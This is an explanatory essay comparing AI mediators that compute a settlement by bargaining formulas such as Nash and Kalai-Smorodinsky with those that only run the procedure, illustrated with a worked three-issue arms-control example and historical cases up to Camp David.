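# AI mediators between rival states: computing a fair settlement or running a fair procedure

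## What it means for a mediator between states to be impartial

A mediator is a third party that helps two sides reach an agreement but cannot impose one. When two hostile governments cannot settle a dispute by talking directly, they sometimes ask another government, a United Nations official or a trusted individual to mediate. They could also ask an AI system, but they would have to decide what kind of work to give it.

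An AI mediator between rival states can act as a computing broker or a procedural broker. A computing broker proposes the terms of an agreement. Each government reports what it wants and how much it wants it, and the system uses a definition of fairness published in advance to calculate a proposed agreement from those preferences, called a computed settlement. A procedural broker runs the talks but proposes nothing, leaving the terms to the two delegations. It keeps the draft text, carries messages, and gives both sides the same time and notice. It aims at procedural neutrality, which means treating the parties alike at every step while favouring no particular outcome.

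*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) reports a small-scale test of something close to a mediator that computes a settlement. A confidential language model inferred the interests of two real parties from a short conversation with each, then proposed replacement terms that took effect only if both accepted. The researchers knew of no earlier published study with that design. The parties were not governments, though, and international law gives governments very wide freedom to refuse proposed terms.

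### Why either state can walk away

Under the Hague *Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* (1907), a mediator, unlike an arbitrator, cannot bind the parties. Mediation has "exclusively the character of advice", and the mediator's functions end once either party, or the mediator, declares that the parties do not accept the proposed means of reconciliation. A state that accepts mediation may keep mobilising its army unless the two sides have agreed otherwise.

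Arbitrators decide a dispute between states. The states choose the arbitrators, and by going to arbitration they agree to comply with the award in good faith. The arbitrators must give reasons for the award, which cannot be appealed.

A computed settlement resembles an arbitral award because it applies a rule to a case and can show its reasons, but it would have only the legal force of advice. If the two governments signed a treaty that made the system's answer binding, the system would be an arbitrator, and most of what follows would change. Even arbitration may not end a dispute. The United Nations' *Handbook on the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes between States* (1992) includes the case of Chile and Argentina, which were still in dispute over how to implement the 1977 Beagle Channel award when they agreed, in January 1979, to let Cardinal Antonio Samoré mediate.

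Consent also has to last. According to the United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012), parties may withdraw consent after giving it, especially when they are divided internally. Until it signs, each government can compare the proposed deal with what it would get by leaving, and a mediator has to work within that limit whether it computes a settlement or runs a procedure.

### Helping the parties talk, and proposing terms

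*Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compares three mediating styles in international crises between 1918 and 2001. Facilitation means helping the parties communicate, which is what a procedural broker does. Formulation means proposing terms of settlement, as a computing broker does. Manipulation adds threats and rewards, which an AI system does not have unless a powerful state backs it.

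Diplomats have older terms for roughly the same division. In the United Nations handbook, a third party that offers "good offices" brings the disputants together and passes each side's position to the other, while a mediator also advances its own proposals. By that strict definition a procedural broker is not mediating, but usage has varied. The Hague Convention treats the two as largely interchangeable. The United Nations guidance of 2012 lists good offices separately but defines mediation broadly, as a third party helping the disputants, with their consent, to develop agreements they can all accept. A procedural broker fits that definition. The guidance adds that mediators usually have significant room to make proposals about procedure, while their room to make proposals about substance varies and can change over time.

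A mediator's role can shift from procedure to substance in the middle of the talks. In the 1962 negotiations over West New Guinea, the UN Secretary-General wanted a "moderator" to help with secret informal talks, whose only purpose was to draft an agenda for formal negotiations. The moderator came to think that the parties would have to negotiate the agreement itself in those secret talks. A human mediator can make that shift gradually, without anyone clearly authorising it. Two governments that had agreed on a purely procedural AI mediator would want to know if it did the same.

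### Even-handed treatment and even-handed terms

"Impartial" can describe how a mediator treats the parties or how fair the terms are to them. The United Nations uses the first sense. It says a mediator should run a balanced process that treats all actors fairly, and should have no material interest in the outcome. A mediator could meet both conditions and still preside over a very lopsided treaty. The UN also distinguishes impartiality from neutrality, because its mediators typically have a mandate to uphold certain universal principles and may have to explain this to the parties.

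Some scholars define mediation as impartial. Svensson (2013), in *Research on Bias in Mediation*, objects that this definition would prevent anyone from studying whether bias helps or hurts, which he treats as an open empirical question. Experimenters can also separate bias in a proposal's content from bias in the third party making it. Arad and Carnevale (1994), in *Partisanship Effects in Judgments of Fairness and Trust in Third Parties*, did this when they asked pro-Israeli and neutral subjects to judge third-party proposals for resolving the conflict in Jerusalem.

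Scholars have long disagreed about whether a mediator should care about the terms of a settlement at all. In 1981 the planning scholar Lawrence Susskind argued that mediators of environmental disputes should not be neutral. He said they should consider groups not represented in the negotiations, long-term and spillover effects, and joint gains the parties might have missed. Joseph Stulberg replied in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation* (1981) that a mediator who takes on these concerns stops being predictable or consistent, and that mediators need a commitment to neutrality to act responsibly.

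An AI mediator that computes a settlement does not fit either side of this debate very well. It pursues joint gains, as Susskind wanted, but it follows a public rule, so the objection that it is unpredictable is much weaker. Any good objection would have to be a different one, perhaps that the two governments never agreed on the rule.

### Does a fair process make a fair result?

Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999) distinguishes three ways a procedure can relate to a just result, and they closely fit the two brokers.

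Several people want to divide a cake and agree that equal shares are fair. One person cuts and gets the last piece, so the cutter makes the slices equal out of self-interest. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice, because there is a standard for the right result that does not depend on the procedure, and the procedure is sure to meet it. He thought such cases rare, if not impossible, where much is at stake in practice. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, describes a two-person version in which each person gets at least half the cake by their own estimation. The words "by their own estimation" matter for states, which may value the same slice quite differently.

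A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. It also has an independent standard, which is that the court should convict the defendant if and only if the defendant committed the offence. But no set of rules guarantees that result, and a properly conducted trial can still convict an innocent person.

Gambling has no independent standard for who ought to end up with what. If people make a series of fair bets, freely and without cheating, any resulting distribution of money is fair, or at least not unfair. This is pure procedural justice, in which the fairness of the result comes entirely from the procedure.

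A computing broker is supposed to have an independent standard of fairness, a formula that identifies the fair agreement. With the right inputs, it would always reach that agreement, which would make it an example of perfect procedural justice. But the inputs come from governments with good reasons to slant them, so a realistic computing broker is closer to a trial, which can reach the wrong verdict. It is arguably worse off than a trial, because people broadly agree on what a correct verdict is. But economists have several formulas for a fair bargain (the Nash solution is the best known), and these can give different terms for the same facts.

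A procedural broker judges a settlement only by the procedure that produced it, so whatever the two governments sign at the end of a properly run process counts as fair. Rawls adds that the parties must actually carry the procedure out. A distribution can't be called just on the ground that a fair procedure could have led to it, since almost any distribution would pass that test. A capable AI mediator might predict rather well where the talks would end, and announcing the prediction would save months, but the predicted settlement would lack the fairness that holding the talks would have given it.

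Rawls's other condition is harder for the procedural broker to meet. The bets are fair only if people enter them freely and under fair conditions, and to extend the idea to the shares of a whole society, Rawls required just background institutions. Rival states have no such institutions. If one state would lose much less than the other if the talks failed, even a perfectly even-handed process will carry that advantage into the agreement. A defender of the procedural broker can reply that the usual formulas for computing a settlement do the same, because they take as an input what each side would get if the talks failed. That reply seems right, so an unjust balance of power is about equally strong an objection to both brokers.

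Procedures can also matter apart from their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on justice gives as examples whether people get an adequate chance to press their claims and whether they have to reveal information they find humiliating. A broker that computes a settlement has a drawback here, because it needs each government to state what it would give up and how much.

### The example in numbers

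States A and B are negotiating over missile ceilings, inspection quotas and sanctions relief. All three issues are divisible, so they can settle each one wholly on A's terms, wholly on B's, or anywhere in between. A state wins an issue when it gets its own terms in full.

Utility is a number that represents how much a party values an outcome. For A, winning on missile ceilings is worth 60 points, inspection quotas 25 and sanctions relief 15. For B, the same issues are worth 30, 30 and 40. Winning half an issue is worth half its points, and points add up across issues. Each party's points sum to 100 only by convention, so we can't infer from them that ten points mean as much to A as they do to B.

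If the talks fail, A gets a utility of 20 and B gets 10. These payoffs are the disagreement point. A would reject any deal worth less than 20 to it, and B would reject any deal worth less than 10.

The feasible set contains every pair of utilities that a possible agreement would give the two sides. Giving each issue entirely to one state or the other produces eight packages, and splitting issues produces the outcomes between them. An agreement is efficient if it cannot be improved for one side without making the other worse off.

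| A wins | B wins | Utility (A, B) | Efficient? | Both do better than if talks fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything | nothing | (100, 0) | yes | no |
| missiles, inspections | sanctions | (85, 40) | yes | yes |
| missiles, sanctions | inspections | (75, 30) | no | yes |
| missiles | inspections, sanctions | (60, 70) | yes | yes |
| inspections, sanctions | missiles | (40, 30) | no | yes |
| inspections | missiles, sanctions | (25, 70) | no | yes |
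| sanctions | missiles, inspections | (15, 60) | no | no |
| nothing | everything | (0, 100) | yes | no |

The efficient agreements form a line called the efficient frontier. It starts at (100, 0), where A wins everything. Issues then go to B in order of how much B gains for each point A loses, starting with the highest ratio. Sanctions relief goes first because B gains 40 points while A loses 15, a ratio of about 2.7, which leads to (85, 40). Inspection quotas go next, with B gaining 30 and A losing 25, a ratio of 1.2, which leads to (60, 70). Missile ceilings go last, with B gaining 30 and A losing 60, and the line ends at (0, 100). Straight segments join these points because the states can split an issue. For example, if A concedes half of sanctions relief, the result is (92.5, 20).

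The disagreement point limits how much each side can get. B needs at least 10, and A loses least by providing this through a concession of a quarter of sanctions relief, so A can get at most 96.25. A needs at least 20, which it gets by keeping a third of its position on missile ceilings, so B can get at most 90.

Splitting every issue evenly can leave both states worse off than a trade would, even though it looks impartial. An even split gives each state 50 points, but if A takes missile ceilings and B takes the other two issues, A gets 60 and B gets 70. To find that trade, somebody has to notice that the two states care about different things, and language models seem fairly good at prompting this. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), AI mediators in disputes between buyers and sellers suggested trade-offs far more often than human mediators did, averaging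 0.38 on the study's measure against 0.07. It is debatable whether such a suggestion still counts as facilitation. Asking "Could you trade sanctions relief for missile ceilings?" is much less prescriptive than proposing a draft treaty, but it does point the parties towards one part of the frontier.

More than one settlement can also be efficient. Both (85, 40) and (60, 70) are, but A prefers the first and B the second, so choosing between them takes either another rule or more bargaining.

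### Checking the mediator and accepting the result

Suppose that A and B arrive, by whichever route, at (60, 70). A's government has to ask whether it can check that the mediator was even-handed and whether it would accept the result. It could answer yes to one question and no to the other. For example, A's experts might review everything the mediator did and find no fault, but A's parliament might still reject a deal in which B won two of the three issues.

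Carnevale and Choi argue in *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes* that a mediator closer to one side can still be effective, especially if it acts even-handedly. A mediator that favours neither side can also look partial. Svensson, who writes mainly about civil wars, gives the example of Norway in Sri Lanka. Norway supported the Tamil Tigers' side of the peace machinery because the process needed it, and came to look partial to the rebels. Treating the government and the rebels exactly alike would have risked undermining the weaker of the two.

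If a computing broker proposed the deal, A can check the terms against the published rule, provided it trusts the inputs. With a procedural broker, there is no standard beyond the procedure, so the numbers 60 and 70 are not evidence of anything, and A would have to examine how the broker handled each message and draft.

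## The case for computing a settlement

A human mediator who drafts a treaty makes hundreds of small choices about its terms, and any of them could favour one side. People who support computed settlements want to remove those choices. If two governments adopt a rule before anyone knows whom it will benefit, and an AI mediator does nothing but apply it correctly, the sympathies of the mediator or the company that built it can't affect the terms. A government that loses on some issue can also tell its parliament that the terms came from a rule it had agreed to, not from a mediator who favoured the other side.

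A program can also search every possible agreement, so it will find any trade that tired delegations might overlook.

In economics, a bargaining rule takes the feasible set and the disagreement point and returns one pair of utilities. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) explains that a rule can serve either as a prediction of what the parties will agree on or as advice, like an arbitrator's, about what they should agree on. A computing broker uses it as advice. The best-known rule started out as a prediction, so its assumptions should be re-examined when a mediator uses it.

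### Nash's four conditions

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much two people should expect to gain from a chance to bargain. He assumed that both were highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He wrote down conditions, or axioms, that any sensible answer ought to meet, and proved that only one answer meets them all. He did not try to describe the two people's offers and counter-offers.

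The first condition is efficiency. Rational bargainers would not stop at a deal when another would be better for both.

Symmetry requires that if the feasible set and the disagreement point look the same from both sides, both sides get the same payoff. Nash justified this by assuming that the bargainers were equally skilled. That assumption is doubtful for two governments, but a mediator can instead justify symmetry on the grounds that it should not distinguish between the parties when the numbers are the same for both.

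Scale invariance requires that the settlement not depend on the units in which each side states its preferences. In Nash's theory, utilities represent how a party would choose between gambles, such as whether it would take a certain deal over a coin toss between a better one and a worse one. Doubling all of a party's numbers, or adding ten to each, does not change those choices, so it should not change the settlement. B therefore gains nothing by inflating its points from 30, 30 and 40 to 300, 300 and 400.

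The last condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives. If some of the agreements the parties passed over become impossible, their choice should stay the same.

Write a and b for the utilities that an agreement gives A and B, and a₀ and b₀ for what they get if the talks fail. The only rule that meets all four conditions picks, from the agreements that leave neither side worse off than failure, the one that maximises

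(a − a₀) × (b − b₀)

The Nash solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over failure. In the example, the best agreements give A its way on missile ceilings and B its way on sanctions relief, and leave inspection quotas to be divided. If B gets a share s of the inspection issue, A's gain is 65 − 25s and B's is 30 + 30s. The product is highest when s is 0.8, so B gets 80% of its way on inspections. A's utility is then 65 and B's is 64, which are gains of 45 and 54, with a product of 2,430. Giving B the whole issue would lower the product to 2,400, and giving it all to A would lower it to 1,950.

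The proof that these four mild conditions leave only one answer is short, and the example is enough to follow it. Scale invariance allows a change of units, so we can measure A's gains in units of 45 and B's in units of 54. The Nash solution is then the point (1, 1). In these units, each bit of the inspection issue that A concedes lowers A's gain by exactly as much as it raises B's, so the two gains add up to 2 all along that stretch of the frontier, and no possible agreement has a larger total.

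All the real agreements fit inside a larger, symmetrical set with the same ceiling of 2. Efficiency and symmetry leave (1, 1) as the only answer for this larger set. The point (1, 1) is also one of the real agreements, so by independence it is still the answer when the imaginary ones are removed. In the original units it is (65, 64). The same steps work for any two parties who can mix agreements, by splitting issues or by drawing lots.

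Symmetry allows unequal gains. In Nash's example, two people, Bill and Jack, barter a book, a whip, a pen and other small goods. At the solution Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, but each man's units are arbitrary, so the figures don't show that Bill did better.

A great power might reject the symmetry condition. Without it, as Kıbrıs explains, the other three conditions leave a family of weighted Nash rules, which give each party a weight for its bargaining power. If A's weight were 0.6 and B's 0.4, the settlement would give A 74 and B about 53. The governments would already have written this favouritism into the rule, so the mediator would still have nothing to decide.

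### Two other rules

Economists have disputed independence of irrelevant alternatives more than any other condition. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, notes that Nash had misgivings about it by 1953. In 1957 Luce and Raiffa objected that options can disappear in a way that favours one party, which seems to call for an adjustment in that party's favour.

Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed a replacement in 1975. They kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, but swapped independence for individual monotonicity. Under this condition, a party should not end up worse off when new agreements become possible, as long as the best outcome the other side could hope for has not improved.

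The Nash solution can break this condition. Suppose a technical problem ties two of the issues together, so that whatever share of the inspection issue A concedes, it must also concede two-thirds of that share on missile ceilings. The Nash solution would then give A 72 and B 50. Engineers later find a way to separate the issues. This makes new agreements possible without ruling out any old ones, and the most that either side could hope for stays the same. Yet the Nash solution now gives A only 65. A would have reason to wish the engineers had failed, which is awkward for a rule meant to encourage joint problem-solving.

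The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. Write aₘₐₓ for the most A could get from any deal that B would still accept, and bₘₐₓ for the most B could get from any deal that A would accept. The solution is the efficient agreement at which

(a − a₀) / (aₘₐₓ − a₀) = (b − b₀) / (bₘₐₓ − b₀)

In the example, A's utility could reach at most 96.25, a gain of 76.25, and B's could reach at most 90, a gain of 80. Under this rule, each side gets about 63% of its maximum gain. B gets 68% of what it wants on inspections, and the utilities are 68.0 for A and 60.4 for B. When the engineers separate the two issues, the rule raises A's utility from 64 to 68.

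The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has a weakness of its own, because it depends on agreements that nobody expects to sign. Suppose that B's parliament passes a law against any deal without full sanctions relief. The most A can hope for drops from 96.25 to 85. The Nash solution doesn't change, since it already gave B full sanctions relief, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution raises B's share of the inspection issue from 68% to 82%. Luce and Raiffa might see that as the adjustment they asked for, but A would probably see it as a reward for passing the law and would start drafting one of its own. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, which seeks to reconcile the two, points out that no rule in the standard class can satisfy both independence and monotonicity.

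The egalitarian solution is simpler. It is the efficient agreement at which both sides gain the same amount:

a − a₀ = b − b₀

In the example, each side gains 49.1 points, which brings the utilities to 69.1 and 59.1. B gets 64% of what it wants on inspections. The rule satisfies a stronger version of monotonicity, under which no party loses when new agreements become possible.

The egalitarian solution gives up scale invariance, because equal gains mean something only if a point for A is worth as much as a point for B. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a basic split in bargaining theory over such comparisons. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions treat utilities as numbers with no meaning outside one party's preferences, while the egalitarian solution treats them as real amounts, such as what a party would be willing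 to pay.

If B's officials stated the same preferences on a scale of 200 points, the egalitarian solution would cut B's share of the inspection issue from 64% to 6%. Requiring both sides' points to add up to 100 prevents that trick. But that total is only a convention, so equal gains in points may not benefit both sides equally.

### Who chooses the rule?

| Rule | B's share of the inspection issue | Utility (A, B) | Gain over failed talks (A, B) |
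|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 80% | (65.0, 64.0) | (45.0, 54.0) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 68% | (68.0, 60.4) | (48.0, 50.4) |
| Egalitarian | 64% | (69.1, 59.1) | (49.1, 49.1) |

All three rules give A its way on missile ceilings and B its way on sanctions relief, and they differ only on inspections. All three are symmetric, so a commitment to treat the parties alike does not help to choose among them. Each government can also see that A does best under the egalitarian rule and B under the Nash rule. If the mediator picked the rule, it could again favour one side.

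Designers of AI systems have not agreed on one rule either. *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (Shea and Yu, 2024) describes an AI car seller that aims for the egalitarian solution. The seller would take no less than $12,500 and the buyer would pay no more than $13,500, so the target was the midpoint. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules would also pick the midpoint when only the price is at stake and both sides value each dollar equally. The choice of rule starts to matter when the parties care about several things to different degrees, as states usually do.

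Still, the states have much less to argue about when choosing a rule than when bargaining over the settlement itself. Without a rule, the efficient deals that both states would accept give A anywhere from 20 to 96.25 points. The three rules give A between 65 and 69. Even under the rule it likes least, each state gains at least 45 points over failed talks, so it would be foolish to let the talks fail over a difference of four or five points. The range could be wider in another dispute, but I think that at worst the states would still be bargaining, over a much narrower range than before.

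The usual reply to the problem of choosing a rule is that the governments can agree on one before they submit their preferences. A could not then pick the egalitarian rule for the four extra points it would give A.

In a one-off dispute between old rivals, agreeing on the rule before submitting preferences probably does very little to hide which rule favors each side. A already knows its own preferences, and its diplomats and spies can estimate B's. Their estimates don't have to be very good. Suppose A is unsure whether B would get 0, 10 or 20 points if talks broke down. In all three cases, A does roughly four points better under the egalitarian rule than under the Nash rule.

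Choosing a rule would work better if the governments did it years ahead, for a whole series of disputes. A state that would gain from the Nash rule in one dispute might lose from it in the next, and neither state could easily work out whether it would gain overall. But some traits, such as caution, last from one dispute to the next. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country negotiating its tariff rate as it joins the European Union. The country wants a high tariff and the Union wants a low one. If both are equally willing to take risks, every rule sets the tariff at 0.5, halfway along the scale. If the country is more cautious than the Union, the Nash rule sets it at 0.33 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule at 0.38. A government that expects always to be more afraid of a breakdown than its rivals therefore has a reason to oppose the Nash rule, however early the governments choose.

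Self-interested parties might choose the Nash rule anyway. Kıbrıs describes a game, analysed by Van Damme in 1986, in which each party names a bargaining rule. If the two rules give different answers, the parties rule out every agreement that would give either of them more than its own rule did. They then apply both rules to the remaining agreements, and repeat the process as often as necessary. For a large class of rules, the game's only equilibrium is for both parties to name the Nash rule.

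This is a good argument for the Nash rule if both governments have agreed to play that game. A has no reason to agree, since it can see that the game leads to the rule that suits B. Economists have designed other games that lead to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so the governments would now have to agree on a game instead of a rule.

An early choice also leaves each side free to misreport its preferences afterwards. Under the Nash rule, when everyone knows which outcomes each side prefers but not how cautious it is, each side does best to appear as willing to take risks as it plausibly can, whatever the other does. With a single good to divide, the result is an equal split. Two governments could therefore spend months preparing submissions for a sophisticated formula and get the same result as if they had simply divided the good in half.

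### Adjusted winner

In the 1990s Steven Brams, a political scientist, and Alan Taylor, a mathematician, devised adjusted winner, a method that negotiators can work through with pencil and paper. Each side distributes 100 points across the issues, and each issue goes at first to the side that put more points on it. The side that is ahead then hands over issues, or parts of issues, until both sides have the same number of points, each by its own count. It starts with the issue on which the two sides' valuations are closest in ratio, because there it gives up the fewest points for each point the other side gains.

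In the example, A first wins missile ceilings, for 60 points, and B wins the other two issues, for 70. B is ahead, so it gives A about 18% of the inspection issue, and each side ends up with 64.5 points. B keeps 82% of that issue, slightly more than the Nash rule would give it.

Adjusted winner ignores the disagreement point. This is appealing because the states don't have to reveal or argue about what they would do if the talks failed, and a state with a strong fallback gets no larger share for it. But ignoring the disagreement point is also the method's main problem, because if A could get 70 points by walking away, it would reject the 64.5 points the method assigns it.

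According to the magazine Pacific Standard, Brams's aims include efficiency and envy-freeness, meaning neither side would rather have the other's share. He recommends adjusted winner for things the parties can divide, such as land. Brams and Denoon (1996), in *Fair Division*, proposed it for the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, which China, Taiwan, Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei all claim in whole or in part. The method would first divide sovereignty over the islands between China and the members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. The ASEAN claimants would then divide their part among themselves.

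That plan turns a dispute with many parties into one with two, as the method requires. But four governments with competing claims would have to agree on a single list of points before they know which islands each will get, and that could be about as hard as settling the original dispute.

### What AI makes practical

These formulas are old, but negotiators rarely use them, partly because they require a utility for every possible agreement. Dividing a hundred points among three issues is manageable, but a real treaty has dozens of clauses that affect one another, and no foreign ministry has a function that assigns a utility to a draft treaty.

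Mediator.ai, a service that launched in April 2026, tries to get around this with language models. Its founder, posting as sanity in *Show HN*, had come across the Nash solution some years earlier, after looking for a systematic way to write a prenuptial agreement. He or she concluded that even experts struggle to supply utility functions. Language models are good at judging which of two drafts a given person would prefer, though they are not good at scoring a draft directly.

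The service therefore interviews each party about what it wants. A language model then compares draft agreements in pairs on that party's behalf, and the program estimates each draft's utility to the party from the results, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. A genetic algorithm searches for the draft with the highest Nash product by repeatedly keeping the better drafts, altering them and combining them.

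This removes an obstacle, because a government could compare two drafts much more easily than it could write down a formula for its interests. But a comparison shows only which draft a party prefers, and the Nash solution also depends on how strong that preference is. Kıbrıs cites Shapley's 1969 proof that, when two parties have a continuous range of possible agreements, any rule based only on rankings either lets one party dictate the outcome or always produces disagreement. So the program also has to estimate the strength of preferences, perhaps from how consistently the model picks one draft over another. That consistency reflects the model's confidence, which may have little to do with how much risk a government would take to get the better draft.

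*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* describes an algorithm that does not use utilities. The mediator knows only the direction in which each party would most like to change the current proposal, and adjusts the proposal step by step. Under certain mathematical conditions, the algorithm converges on a point where no small change would help both sides. Shapley's result seems not to apply to it, because it works with the terms themselves, while the classical rules use only utilities. This design may be more natural for states, since delegations already tell mediators things like "we would most like to see fewer inspections."

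*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) keeps the Nash solution as the target and trains a diffusion model to reach it. Diffusion models can generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. This one generates a pair of utilities. In the last steps, the program pushes the pair towards a higher Nash product and away from anything worse than the disagreement point.

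The measure was Nash efficiency, the average Nash product of the system's proposals divided by the average product at the true Nash solution. The system scored 99.45% on synthetic disputes. On CaSiNo, a collection of human negotiations over food, water and firewood for a camping trip, it scored 54.24%. On Deal or No Deal, in which people divide books, hats and balls, it scored 88.67%. No proposal left either side worse off than it would have been with no deal. Three models that learned only to imitate human negotiators scored 0.03% or less on CaSiNo, because those negotiators had often settled for much less than they could have had.

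A score of 54% is not very good, given that splitting every issue down the middle would score 49% in the example. The scores may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the settings for each dataset by comparing results on the test data.

The gap between the synthetic and the human disputes is probably related to how the system represents the possible outcomes. Its guidance assumes that the efficient frontier is an arc of a circle, which suits tidy synthetic data, but real frontiers have other shapes. The best point on that arc would give A about 73 and B about 68, but when A gets 73, B can really get only about 54. The system outputs utilities rather than draft terms, so the two governments could not tell from the output that no treaty could deliver those utilities.

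The study also takes each side's priorities and disagreement point as known. Once A and B have written theirs down, a few lines of ordinary code can find the exact Nash solution. AI is more useful for the earlier work of finding out what each government wants and which treaties are possible. Mediator.ai is unpolished, but it is at least meant to do that work.

### The numbers that go in

Any faults in the inputs carry over into the computed settlement. If B falsely claimed that it would get 22 points from failed talks instead of 10, the Nash rule would give it the whole inspection issue, and checking the calculation would not expose the false claim. A could also change the inputs without lying. If it could cut B's payoff from failed talks from 10 points to 0, for example through a blockade, A's own utility under the Nash rule would rise from 65 to about 69.

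Someone also has to write the list of issues. Leaving out sanctions relief would remove most of the room for a trade, because it is the issue on which B gains the most for each point A gives up.

The rules use only the numbers. Kıbrıs notes that critics have long objected that two negotiations with the same feasible set and the same disagreement point get the same solution, however much they differ in other ways. If A believes that B broke an earlier treaty, none of these formulas will reflect that unless A's negotiators find a way to include it in their points.

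## The case for running only a procedure

With a procedural broker, A's negotiators can raise the broken treaty, demand an apology or tougher inspections, and decide for themselves what either is worth. The people who must defend the agreement at home decide what goes into it, and supporters of purely procedural mediation think this matters more than reaching the best point on a frontier.

They also doubt that there is a right answer for a mediator to find. Two companies in the same country share courts, laws and some customs about fair dealing, but A and B may share little more than a few treaties, which they interpret differently. A mediator that applies one of the rival formulas therefore relies on a view of fairness that perhaps neither government holds.

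Proposing a result also changes the talks. If a mediator proposes that B should get 80% of what it wants on inspections, B will probably never again accept 70%, and A will have to argue with the mediator as well as with B. If the talks fail, B will probably open the next round by demanding what the mediator proposed.

Supporters of computed settlements can argue, with some justification, that governments that choose a rule also take responsibility for its result. But governments change, and a minister who has to close missile bases may feel little loyalty to a formula that a predecessor signed.

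### Facilitators and evaluators

American lawyers had much the same argument in the 1990s about mediating lawsuits. In *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques*, Riskin (1996) proposed a grid for classifying mediators, partly to help people choose a mediator. Bond explains in *Riskin's Grid* that one axis runs from facilitative to evaluative mediators, and the other from those who define the problem narrowly to those who define it broadly. In a contract dispute, a narrow, evaluative mediator might tell both firms what a court would probably award, while a broad, facilitative one might ask whether they want to go on doing business together.

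Kovach and Love, two law professors, argued in 1996 that "evaluative mediation" is a contradiction in terms. They thought the parties should do the evaluating, and that a mediator who assesses legal claims, proposes terms, pushes a settlement or predicts what a court would do is doing a different job, because such an assessment "invariably favors one side over the other". Love (1997), in *The Top Ten Reasons Why Mediators Should Not Evaluate*, objected to mediators giving advice and opinions generally, and most of all to their pressing the parties to accept them. Joseph Stulberg, who had defended mediator neutrality against Lawrence Susskind in 1981, also opposed evaluative mediation.

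"Invariably" is too strong, because a mediator who points out that (60, 70) is better for both A and B than an even split on every issue favours neither of them. But Kovach and Love are right about the choice between (60, 70) and (85, 40), where any opinion favours one side.

Most mediators accept Riskin's observation that mediation in practice includes both styles. The professional codes don't settle the matter. Kovach and Love read the American Joint Standards for mediators as prohibiting professional advice, but a footnote in *Ethics Mediation Evaluation Some Troublesome Questions* contrasts their reading with Riskin's account, in which the standards came out of disagreement and compromise. By 1998 the objection had narrowed. *Mapping Mediation*, an article written against Riskin's grid, accepts that a mixture of the two styles could be useful but argues that evaluation by a neutral should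 not be called mediation. The dispute is therefore partly about a word, which two governments could ignore as long as they knew which service they were getting.

The case against evaluation is probably stronger between states than between litigants. In a lawsuit, an evaluative mediator helps most by predicting what the court will decide. Rival states seldom have a court to turn to if the talks fail. Their mediator would have to predict an arms race or a war instead, and each government will trust its own forecast more because it has secret information about its own forces.

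### The single negotiating text

A mediator that won't judge the terms still needs a method for reaching a treaty. The best-known method is the single negotiating text, a draft that the mediator holds, both sides criticise, and the mediator revises until it can find no further improvement. Roger Fisher and William Ury popularised it as the one-text procedure in *Getting to Yes* (1981), and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa discussed it in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982).

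The mediator first meets each delegation alone and asks about its interests, meaning what it needs and fears rather than what it demands. A's delegates explain that their country's defence depends on its missiles. B's delegates explain what sanctions are doing to their economy. Neither delegation has to give the mediator any points.

The mediator then writes a first draft without asking either side to accept it. Suppose it splits every issue evenly, so it is worth 50 to each side. The delegations criticise it separately, so neither has to take a stand in front of the other. A complains most about missile ceilings and B about sanctions relief. The second draft gives B full sanctions relief and A three-quarters of what it wants on missile ceilings. This draft is worth 57.5 to A and 62.5 to B.

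The mediator collects criticism again. A still wants the rest of its missile demands met, and B, now satisfied on sanctions, turns to inspections. A third draft gives A everything it wants on missile ceilings and B 90% of what it wants on inspections, for utilities of 62.5 for A and 67 for B. After that, every change one delegation asks for makes the text worse for the other, so the mediator stops revising and asks both governments to accept or reject the draft.

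None of the formulas would have produced this agreement, and different revisions could have led to another point on the frontier. The mediator reports only that it can't find an agreement both sides would prefer to (62.5, 67), without claiming that this one is fair.

Fisher and Ury say this works because people find it easy to criticise and hard to concede. A negotiator who gives something up expects the other side to ask for more. With a single text, nobody concedes anything until the last question, and by then each government can see everything it would get in return.

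The method also requires less information than a formula. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) contrasts mediation in Raiffa's style with certain auctions, in which a central program collects everyone's full preferences and computes the best allocation in a single step. An iterating mediator learns preferences gradually, and only where the current draft makes them relevant, although a government that has commented on twenty drafts has still revealed a great deal about what it wants.

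### Camp David, 1978

In September 1978 President Jimmy Carter hosted Egyptian President Anwar Sadat and Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin for thirteen days at Camp David, his country retreat. *Getting to Yes* uses the summit as its example of the one-text procedure, and according to LitCharts' study guide to the book, Fisher helped with the drafting.

Carter began the Camp David talks without a draft text. In *Camp David Negotiations* (Eilts, Lewis and colleagues, 1994), the transcript of a panel of American officials, William Quandt of the National Security Council staff recalled that Carter expected to clear up misunderstandings face to face and agree on broad principles within two or three days. Sadat read out a very tough paper at the first meeting, Begin replied to it the next day, and the talks broke down. From then until the deal was done, the Americans carried drafts between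 the two leaders, who did not negotiate in the same room.

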